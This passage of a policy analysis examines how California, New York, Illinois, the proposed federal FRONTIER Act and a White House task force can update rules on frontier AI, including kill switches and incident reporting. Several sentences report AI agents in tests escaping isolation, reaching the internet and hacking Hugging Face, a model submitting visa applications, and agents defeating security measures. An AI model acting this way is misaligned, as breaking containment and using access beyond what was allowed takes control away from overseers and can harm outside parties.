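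In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that bring back some of the outside scrutiny that SB 53 had lost. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organizations that assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry comes with "certain minimum standards", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Neither bill seems to have changed the yearly review or given any agency the power to amend SB 53's definitions.

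Newsom commissioned a second study in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18. The order cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security measures. He asked experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws and to consider how to shut down a dangerous model. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

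The state's Government Operations Agency published the results two months later, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release, the agency recommended that:

- the state, instead of each company, set baseline safety standards;
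- companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies report more kinds of incident;
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state be able to cap the use of AI to develop its own successors.

These proposals all fall outside the three definitions in the yearly review. Because the study was open-ended, it could recommend new duties and powers that the Department of Technology has no instruction to consider, and it was finished before the department's first report was due. But the study happened only because a governor chose to order it after a series of alarming incidents, whereas the yearly review will take place whether or not the next governor is interested.

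Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January 2027 to put the recommendations into law. The department's first review is due on January 1, 2027, so legislators could take up both at once. They could also use the same bill to add catastrophic risk to the definitions that the department reviews.

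## New York: an office that can write rules

New York copied most of California's law on frontier models, but gave a state office the power to write rules. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can add to what developers must report without a new law, but it can't change which harms count as catastrophic.

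The legislature passed a stricter version of the act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

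The amendment replaced the whole text of the act. Edwards (2026) points out in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* that the original act banned companies from releasing unsafe models and the final one does not. The amendment also put the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers and has years of experience with cybersecurity rules.

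### What DIGIT can change

DIGIT's rulemaking power comes from two sentences, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*. The first lets the office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". Under the second, the office "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency and fit the act's purpose. The examples given are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

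"May consider" is oddly weak wording, and a developer could argue that it does not let DIGIT impose anything, but the first sentence allows binding rules, and the second would have little point if the office could only think about new requirements. The table compares some possible changes with the text of the act published by the New York State Senate.

| Change | Could DIGIT make it by rule? |
|---|---|
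| Have developers send it their frameworks | Yes, the act names this |
| Require follow-up information after an incident | Yes, the act names this |
| Require reports of near misses | Probably |
| Spell out what a framework has to describe | Probably |
| Require information about a danger outside the definition of catastrophic risk | Possibly |
| Require a particular safeguard, or ban a release | Almost certainly not |
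| Change the threshold of 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue | No |
| Add a kind of harm to the definition of catastrophic risk | No |

Reports of near misses would be the most useful addition. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under New York's definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same as California's, a developer might not have to report such a break-in.

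DIGIT could require a report anyway, because the act says the extra information is "not limited to" its three examples. Developers would object that the legislature chose a narrow definition of an incident and that DIGIT was widening it by calling the report extra information. DIGIT would have a good reply, because one of the act's stated aims is to let the government monitor "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

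An unlisted harm is harder to address. Suppose again that researchers find that models can secretly push large numbers of people toward self-harm. DIGIT might be able to make developers report what they already know about this, but a developer that had never looked for it would have little to report. DIGIT probably could not make developers test for it, because the extra requirements the act mentions all concern reporting or publishing information.

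DIGIT may be able to ask some new questions without writing a rule, because large developers must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office", though the act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Every three months, they must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can propose a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it, whereas California lets developers choose any reasonable schedule. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine already advises developers to consider asking to send summaries less often.

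The act also lets DIGIT accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. If the federal standard later became too weak, DIGIT would have to withdraw its acceptance. This is one of the few cases where the act requires the office to update a rule.

### The kill switch as a test

In September 2026, Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A kill switch would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Whether DIGIT could require one depends on the rule's terms.

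DIGIT could almost certainly require developers to report whether they can shut a model down, how long a shutdown takes, who can order one and when they last tried one. The act plainly allows requests for safety information like this.

DIGIT could probably go a step further through the frameworks. Each large developer must already describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and DIGIT could require by rule that this description cover shutting a model down. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promised a kill switch would face a penalty if it didn't keep one. But a developer could also write that it had no kill switch, because the act requires it to describe its approach but lets it choose what that approach is.

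A rule that made every developer build a kill switch, or that let the state order a shutdown, would very likely fail in court. DIGIT can implement only what is in the act, and the act doesn't require developers to be able to shut down a model. The penalties also suggest that DIGIT lacks this power. The attorney general can sue a large developer over missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of its own framework, but not over a missing safeguard that DIGIT had ordered. Legislators also removed the ban on releasing unsafe models, which makes it hard to argue that they meant DIGIT to have similar powers.

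New York courts are wary of agencies that settle big policy questions under a broad mandate. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down restrictions on indoor smoking that a health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on any.

So a real kill switch needs a new law. Congress is considering a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to "maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. Hochul may propose her own. She said in November that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). She said this while signing a five-year moratorium on the sale of toys with AI chatbots, a danger that the RAISE Act doesn't cover and DIGIT could not have regulated.

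In its yearly report, due from January 2028, DIGIT can also ask for new powers and recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. California's yearly review doesn't cover that definition. DIGIT will also have read the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks before making its recommendations, while California's reviewers may see neither. But New York's legislature, like California's, doesn't have to respond.

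### How long a rule would take

New York's notice-and-comment process resembles the federal one. Under the State Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes its proposal in the State Register, takes comments for at least 60 days and publishes an assessment of them. If it substantially changes the proposal, it must take comments again.

The Department of Financial Services can also circulate a draft before formally proposing a rule, as it did for a recent rule on "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers pay in installments. *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026), from another law firm, Cooley, gives the dates. The last column of the table applies the same intervals to a DIGIT rule that starts when the RAISE Act takes effect.

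| Stage | Buy-now-pay-later rule | DIGIT rule at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | July 2025 | January 2027 |
| Draft for early comments | February 2026 | August 2027 |
| Formal proposal | July 2026 | January 2028 |
| End of the 60-day comment period | September 2026 | March 2028 |

The department would then need time to answer the comments, so a final rule might come in mid-2028, about a year and a half after the start. In October 2026, open-weight models were six or seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap stayed the same, a dangerous ability that appeared in a closed model could reach open-weight models in less than half the time DIGIT would need to finish a rule about it.

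A reporting rule should take less time than the lending rule, which covers licenses, fees, disclosure and checks on borrowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Unveils Sweeping Regulatory Framework for Buy-Now-Pay-Later Lenders* (2026) predicted that the lending rule would impose significant obligations on lenders. For a single new reporting duty, DIGIT could skip the request for information and write a short draft. Drafting might take three months, comments two, and answering them two or three, for a total of seven or eight months. DIGIT could take longer, though, because it is starting from almost nothing, while the department has long experience with lenders.

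The early draft is probably worth the time when the subject is new. Between February and July the department exempted mortgage loans from the lending rule, dropped a ban on asking borrowers for tips, and added a requirement that lenders give customers an accessible way to make payments. It could make these changes without a second formal notice. Commenters could also use an early draft from DIGIT to catch an error like the one METR found in the federal reporting rule, before DIGIT formally proposes a rule.

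In an emergency, a New York agency can put a rule into effect at once if waiting for comments would be against the public interest. The rule lasts up to 90 days unless the agency renews it. The New York Department of Financial Services has used this power to stop automatic yearly increases in check-cashing fees while it worked out a fairer way to set them. The department says the new fees saved New Yorkers more than $22 million in 2022 and 2023.

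DIGIT could likewise issue an emergency rule after a serious AI incident. If one company's agents escaped from a test, the rule could require every other developer to report within days whether its own test systems had the same weakness. DIGIT could then propose a permanent version through the normal process. An emergency lets the office act sooner but doesn't expand its powers, so it still couldn't require a kill switch.

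### The office so far

Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, little more than three months before the act takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. That experience is useful for checking whether companies have filed the right documents. To decide which new dangers to ask about, the office will also need people who can test models or at least judge other people's tests.

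Large developers pay for the office. The department divides its direct and indirect costs among them in "pro rata shares". This should make hiring easier, since the state can recover the cost of each new employee from companies with revenue above $500 million. The act doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue, so that may well be one of the first things DIGIT has to settle.

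The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer that operates a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest such company's revenue. The attorney general's penalties are larger, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. She has set up a separate unit to enforce the act. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulation by early December 2026.

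The office may soon have better research to draw on. On the day the portal opened, Hochul announced a state center that will test frontier models independently and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Its researchers will also study whether AI systems can be manipulated and whether they compromise privacy (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). These topics go beyond the RAISE Act's list of harms, so the center could find dangers that developers have no duty to look for. But the act doesn't require developers to give the center access to unreleased models.

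Narayan argues that, without any new law, DIGIT could also share companies' confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would especially help states that receive few reports of their own.

The federal government may try to block New York's AI law and the rules made under it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's a prime target. An ambitious DIGIT rule would give the task force more to challenge.

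### Illinois

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, but it is unclear whether any agency there has a general power to write rules like DIGIT's. The state's emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As in New York, large developers file disclosure statements and pay toward the cost of administering the law. The Illinois statute itself also requires outside audits starting in 2028. New York requires no such audits, and DIGIT would struggle to add them by rule, because an audit checks a developer's conduct, which goes beyond requiring it to report or publish information.

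## The FRONTIER Act: rulemaking on a deadline

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of the state legislation on frontier models with federal duties, and would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for keeping those duties current. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and would then review the most important set every year. The Under Secretary could demand more of developers without going back to Congress, but could not add a harm to the definition of catastrophic risk or extend the law to models below its computing threshold.

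Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released in early June. That draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

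### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the text from the US House of Representatives contains all the main rulemaking powers.

| Subsection | What it covers | First deadline | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Procedure: notice and comment for every regulation | None | None |
| (b) | Minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks | 180 days | At least yearly |
| (c) | Licensing of outside verifiers | 180 days | None |
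| (d) | Which changes to a model or framework count as significant | 180 days | None |
| (e) | Forms, redactions and procedures for sharing reports with states | Optional | None |
| (f) | Thresholds for computing, revenue and spending | None | At least every two years |

Subsection (b) gives the Under Secretary the most discretion. The rules must cover at least the topics the bill lists for a framework, such as how a developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model. The Under Secretary could probably also require every framework to include a tested procedure for shutting a model down. Developers must follow their frameworks, so this would amount to the kill switch that New York's office almost certainly cannot require.

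The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", but section 4 of the bill, which contains both the duty to write a framework and the penalty for breaking it, never mentions those requirements. A developer could argue that it only has to do what section 4 lists. A court would probably reject that argument, since the rules would otherwise have no purpose, but adding one sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

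The rules under subsection (d) would determine when a developer has to report on an existing model again. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it makes a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how it deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Suppose a company gives an existing model the ability to run code on outside servers. The weights are the same, but the model can now do much more damage. A rule that counted this as a substantial modification would require a new report, and the Under Secretary could add similar changes to the rule as companies found new ways to use their models.

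### What the Under Secretary could not change

Subsection (f) contradicts itself. It tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best separates dangerous models and developers from the rest, taking account of better algorithms, but it allows only increases. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate the Reason Foundation gives, a developer could match a given ability with about 35% of the computing power after two years. The evidence at the first review might then support a threshold of 3.5 × 10^25 operations, but the Under Secretary would have to leave it at 10^26. The published review needs to explain only whether an increase is warranted, so it might not mention the problem.

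The financial thresholds also move only upward. A developer needs a framework only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. These thresholds cover a well-funded startup with few customers, which the state laws miss because they count only revenue. But a company that spent $300 million to train a dangerous model would not need a framework. If the model was above the computing threshold, the company would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. The heaviest duties, including using a licensed verifier, start at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue over three years.

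The definition of catastrophic risk is fixed. The Under Secretary could not, for example, require frameworks to address a model that secretly pushes large numbers of people toward self-harm, because that harm would not come from a single incident.

Nobody would have to tell Congress about the omission. The Under Secretary must send Congress a yearly report from January 2028, but it need only contain anonymized and aggregated information about safety incidents. By contrast, the report from New York's office must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. Section 3 also does not require the Under Secretary to consult other agencies or commission research, although White House review of the draft rules would give other departments a chance to comment.

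The bill does better at collecting evidence. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents would probably count. The Under Secretary could also require reports to include more information. So the government would hear about many of the near misses that the state laws leave out, and could use them to improve the rules on frameworks.

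### Verifiers whose methods must keep up

The fastest way to update safety practices under the bill is through independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with federal licenses. The largest developers would have to hire one to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this principle is broad, a verifier could expect stronger safeguards as models improved, without waiting for a new rule.

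A license applicant must explain how its tests and methods will "keep pace with technological and organizational changes", and it loses the license if they become obsolete. Each verifier must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

If a new ability or other new information means that a verifier's last favorable finding no longer holds, the verifier must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days, rather than wait for its next report. The developer then has a week to describe its response, and the verifier has another week to judge whether that response is adequate. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer receiving the warning, which is less time than any agency would need to finish a rule.

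But the developer doesn't automatically have to do what the verifier recommends. The bill penalizes developers for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required documents, but not for refusing to take its advice. The Under Secretary could write a rule requiring corrective action in some circumstances, which would be among the most valuable rules in the first set. Verifiers also look only for catastrophic risks as the bill defines them, so they could update the tests for biological weapons every month and still have no reason to test for psychological manipulation.

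Verifiers' independence matters as much as their methods, since the companies they judge would be their customers. Every year the Government Accountability Office would report on the number of verifiers, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the AI industry. It would also recommend changes to protect that independence. These reports could show that the system was failing, but they would not cover new dangers from AI.

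The bill provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking verifiers' licenses. A panel on biological risks could usefully point out that a verifier's tests were out of date, but the bill gives it no role in advising on the rules for frameworks or on harms outside the definition.

### Is 180 days realistic?

On paper, the Under Secretary could meet the deadline, but only with much quicker reviews and probably a shorter comment period than Executive Order 12866 provides for. The order gives the White House's regulatory office up to 90 days for each of its two reviews and recommends at least 60 days for public comments in most cases. Those periods alone add up to 240 days. The table compares an invented schedule that meets the deadline with one that uses the full periods.

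| Step | Rushed schedule | Full review and comment periods |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the rule and analyze its effects | 45 days | 45 days |
| First White House review | 15 days | 90 days |
| Public comments | 45 days | 60 days |
| Answer the comments and revise | 55 days | 60 days |
| Second White House review | 20 days | 90 days |
| **Publication of the final rule** | **Day 180** | **Day 345** |
| Wait before it takes effect | 30 days | 30 days |
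| **Rule in force** | **Day 210** | **Day 375** |

The schedule leaves no time to set up the office. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without waiting for Senate confirmation, which would save months, but the appointee would still need staff who understood both frontier models and administrative law. Those staff would have to write three sets of rules at once. Earlier rulemaking is also discouraging, since part of the process alone took more than 180 days for each of OSHA's 1989 limits and Commerce's reporting rule for AI developers.

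The framework rules would most likely come out on time or a few months late and go little beyond the topics in the bill. The rules for verifiers would take longer because they have to settle conflicts of interest, technical qualifications, minimum standards for assessments and the handling of trade secrets. The Under Secretary could try to skip the comment period by citing the deadline, but courts rarely accept a deadline on its own as good cause.

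Missing the deadline would matter more for verifiers than for frameworks. Suppose the president signs the bill on July 1, 2027. The first rules are due on December 28, but developers don't need to publish frameworks until July 1, 2028. The framework rules could come out five months late and still take effect before the frameworks were due. The duty to hire a verifier has no fixed start date. It begins up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier that can take on the work, so each month of delay in the licensing rules may delay the whole verification system by a month. If the first license came in mid-2028, the largest developers might not need a verifier until mid-2029, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year.

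The earliest a new requirement could bind a developer's framework is therefore July 1, 2028, and only if someone raised it in time for the first rules. If a danger were discovered later, the Under Secretary could act before the yearly review, because the bill also allows updates whenever they are "appropriate". The rushed schedule would take about seven months and the slower one just over a year. Open-weight models are only six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, so even a rushed rule could come after they had gained the ability it addressed.

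### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including a model that the developer uses only internally. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The process then has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
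2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

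A provisional order followed by one final order would last at most 135 days. The rushed schedule for a new rule takes 210 days, so the Secretary would need to renew the order once to keep the restriction in place until the rule took effect. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison.

An order covers one developer, along with modified versions of its model and most later models trained on that model's outputs. Other companies with equally dangerous models would need their own orders, and an order would mostly not reach people who had already downloaded the weights. The Secretary can issue an order only for a present or impending *catastrophic* risk, so an emergency outside the listed harms doesn't qualify.

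The section would also stop the federal government from using other laws to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to cases like the export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Charlie Bullock, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, called it a serious problem that the government could use older laws not designed for frontier AI without giving the company due process. But the ban covers only the risks listed in the definition. For other dangers, officials would still have to rely on the older laws, and it would still be unclear whether those laws apply.

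### A broader power to amend

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted model legislation that would give the regulator more freedom, letting a dedicated government office amend the statute's technical definitions by regulation. The first version, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), combined permits for AI development with hardware monitoring, emergency powers and changes to civil liability. The second, presented in *Model Legislation* (2025), bases the permits on independent private audits. The group calls it "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but also roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity.

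A power over technical definitions would solve the problem with the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, because the office could lower the threshold as algorithms improved. It might not solve the problem of unlisted harms, because a court could easily decide that which harms count as catastrophic is a political question, rather than a technical one like the number of computing operations. A legislature that wants an agency to add harms should say so explicitly.

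The Constitution allows Congress to let an agency decide who faces heavy penalties if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court confirmed this approach in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. One objection is that unelected officials should not make such decisions, but Congress has gone further with drugs. The Controlled Substances Act lets the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, even though people can go to prison for selling it. The Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress could do something similar for AI by letting an agency add a harm for two years, after which the addition would lapse unless Congress made it permanent.

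Companies could also object that they can't plan around a law whose scope keeps changing. The FRONTIER Act addresses this for its own thresholds by requiring that a change take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later duties. An agency with a broader power could follow the same rule, except in emergencies.

It is harder to answer the objection that a future administration might use the power to weaken the law. An official who can add a definition can usually remove one, and the Trump administration quickly revoked the order behind Commerce's earlier AI work. But the FRONTIER Act already carries this risk, because it lets officials raise the thresholds until the law covers hardly anyone. It also prevents them from lowering the thresholds in response to a new danger. It would be safer to allow changes in both directions and require stronger evidence for those that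 reduce coverage.

A broad power also does little if nobody looks for reasons to use it. The statute could require the agency to ask the public and other departments each year what the definitions miss, and to publish its responses.

### What would happen to state updates

The June draft would have preempted, or blocked, state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters think a single federal baseline would reduce fragmentation and help innovation, as the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the provision, warning that it would keep them from acting while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal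 AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework so far but thought the sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

The sponsors narrowed the provision in the July bill. It would now bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had criticized the draft, now supports the bill, according to a press release from Rep. Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, praised the narrower wording in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, though she still wanted some improvements. The sponsors published a draft, heard objections and rewrote it in only seven weeks. This kind of public comment is much quicker than comment on a rule because no agency has to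 defend a bill in court.

The July version blocks fewer laws but has no end date. A three-year limit would have made Congress revisit the subject or let the states resume regulating, much like a periodic review clause.

The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The effects would vary:

| State action | Likely effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| California's duty to publish frameworks | Blocked |
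| A New York rule requiring reports of near misses | Blocked |
| Illinois' audits from 2028 | Blocked |
| The independent testing that California's agency recommended in November | Blocked |
| A state kill switch requirement | Probably allowed, though developers would say it conflicts with federal law |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Probably allowed |
| Safety rules for children's use of chatbots | Allowed |
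| Conditions on the AI that a state buys | Allowed |

California's yearly review could continue, but it would mostly recommend definitions for duties the state could no longer enforce. New York's office would lose nearly all its power to ask new questions. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue over violations. They might well notice a gap as a result, but they would have to ask the federal government to fix it.

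The part on incident reporting is the broadest, covering safety incidents involving any AI model, including those too small for the federal duties. Neither a state nor the Under Secretary could require the developer of a model just below the threshold to report a theft of the model's weights. On incidents, the bill fails the test proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argues that federal law should displace state law only in the specific functions that Congress has chosen to take over.

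The bill would also leave a gap by blocking state laws from the day it became law. The first federal frameworks would be due a year later, and the incident reporting system could take 180 days to set up. States could argue that their existing duties are not "new" and so remain in force, but the bill doesn't define "new", and the sponsors' summary suggests that existing duties would be blocked too. Congress could avoid the dispute by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

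### After the November election

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and had seen no further action by early September. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will decide which AI bills move forward from January. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. President Trump would still have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode his veto, so a bill with Republican sponsors may remain useful. If the sponsors reintroduce the bill, they could fix the one-way thresholds by replacing "increase" with "adjust" in subsection (f). Letting the Under Secretary add a new kind of harm would require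 a new clause and probably a much longer argument.

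## The White House task force: review across agencies

In October 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal work on AI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) They can use classified information that public commenters don't have, and within two months they had agreed with six large companies on dates for a set of safety promises. But the task force has made no rules, and the companies are writing their own standards.

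### The task force and its 120 days

Trump announced the task force in a social media post on October 4. It has a charter but apparently no executive order behind it. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the group. The other leaders, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

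The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the group has until then to report on AI's risks and opportunities. But according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), the White House established the group itself for 120 days, so it may also dissolve in February unless Trump extends it.

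The leaders divided up the work:

- Michael runs a committee on reporting and response. It will design a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards).
- Kupor runs a committee on critical infrastructure, an odd match for a personnel director.
- Ferguson runs a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the White House accord, the safety agreement that the six companies had signed in September.
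- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, leads a study of AI risks.

None of the four leaders comes from the Energy Department, which has the nuclear weapons laboratories, or from the health agencies, which study pathogens. The leaders can still ask those agencies for help.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers, will write the risk study. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These topics are close to the dangers that California, New York and Illinois already list, so officials may well learn more about those dangers from the study without discovering a new kind. Psychological manipulation, for example, would not fit easily under any of the three topics.

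Sacks has also publicly criticized the push for government approval of AI models. In July he said a strong new Chinese model was the result of America "tying itself in knots", partly through that push, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A study he leads is unlikely to recommend government approval, though he may be right about its drawbacks.

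A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident prompted the task force's first action, which came before the official meeting. Its four leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The state laws would probably not have required a report, since nobody was hurt. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its October 15 meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so the warning came with no new penalty. Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, which means using existing laws.

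### Four layers of control

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (the White House's December statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers that each company agreed to put in place:

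1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
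4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the repairs.

The promise about hacking covers break-ins that the state laws mostly leave out. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) explains that it followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The agreement between the president and the companies added this danger to the list within months of the incidents.

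The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on December 3. The table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
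| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is complying |

The standards are due about four months after the accord, which is fast compared with rulemaking. But the companies only have to hire an auditor by December 31, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone outside it had tested any of its safeguards. The White House also wants the controls to cover "critical areas" that it hasn't defined, as Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

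### Who writes the standards, and do they bind anyone?

The six companies write the safety standards, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). They also agreed in September to meet regularly and update the standards as models improve. The task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. The companies may not end up with one shared standard, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards", which would allow each company to adopt its own.

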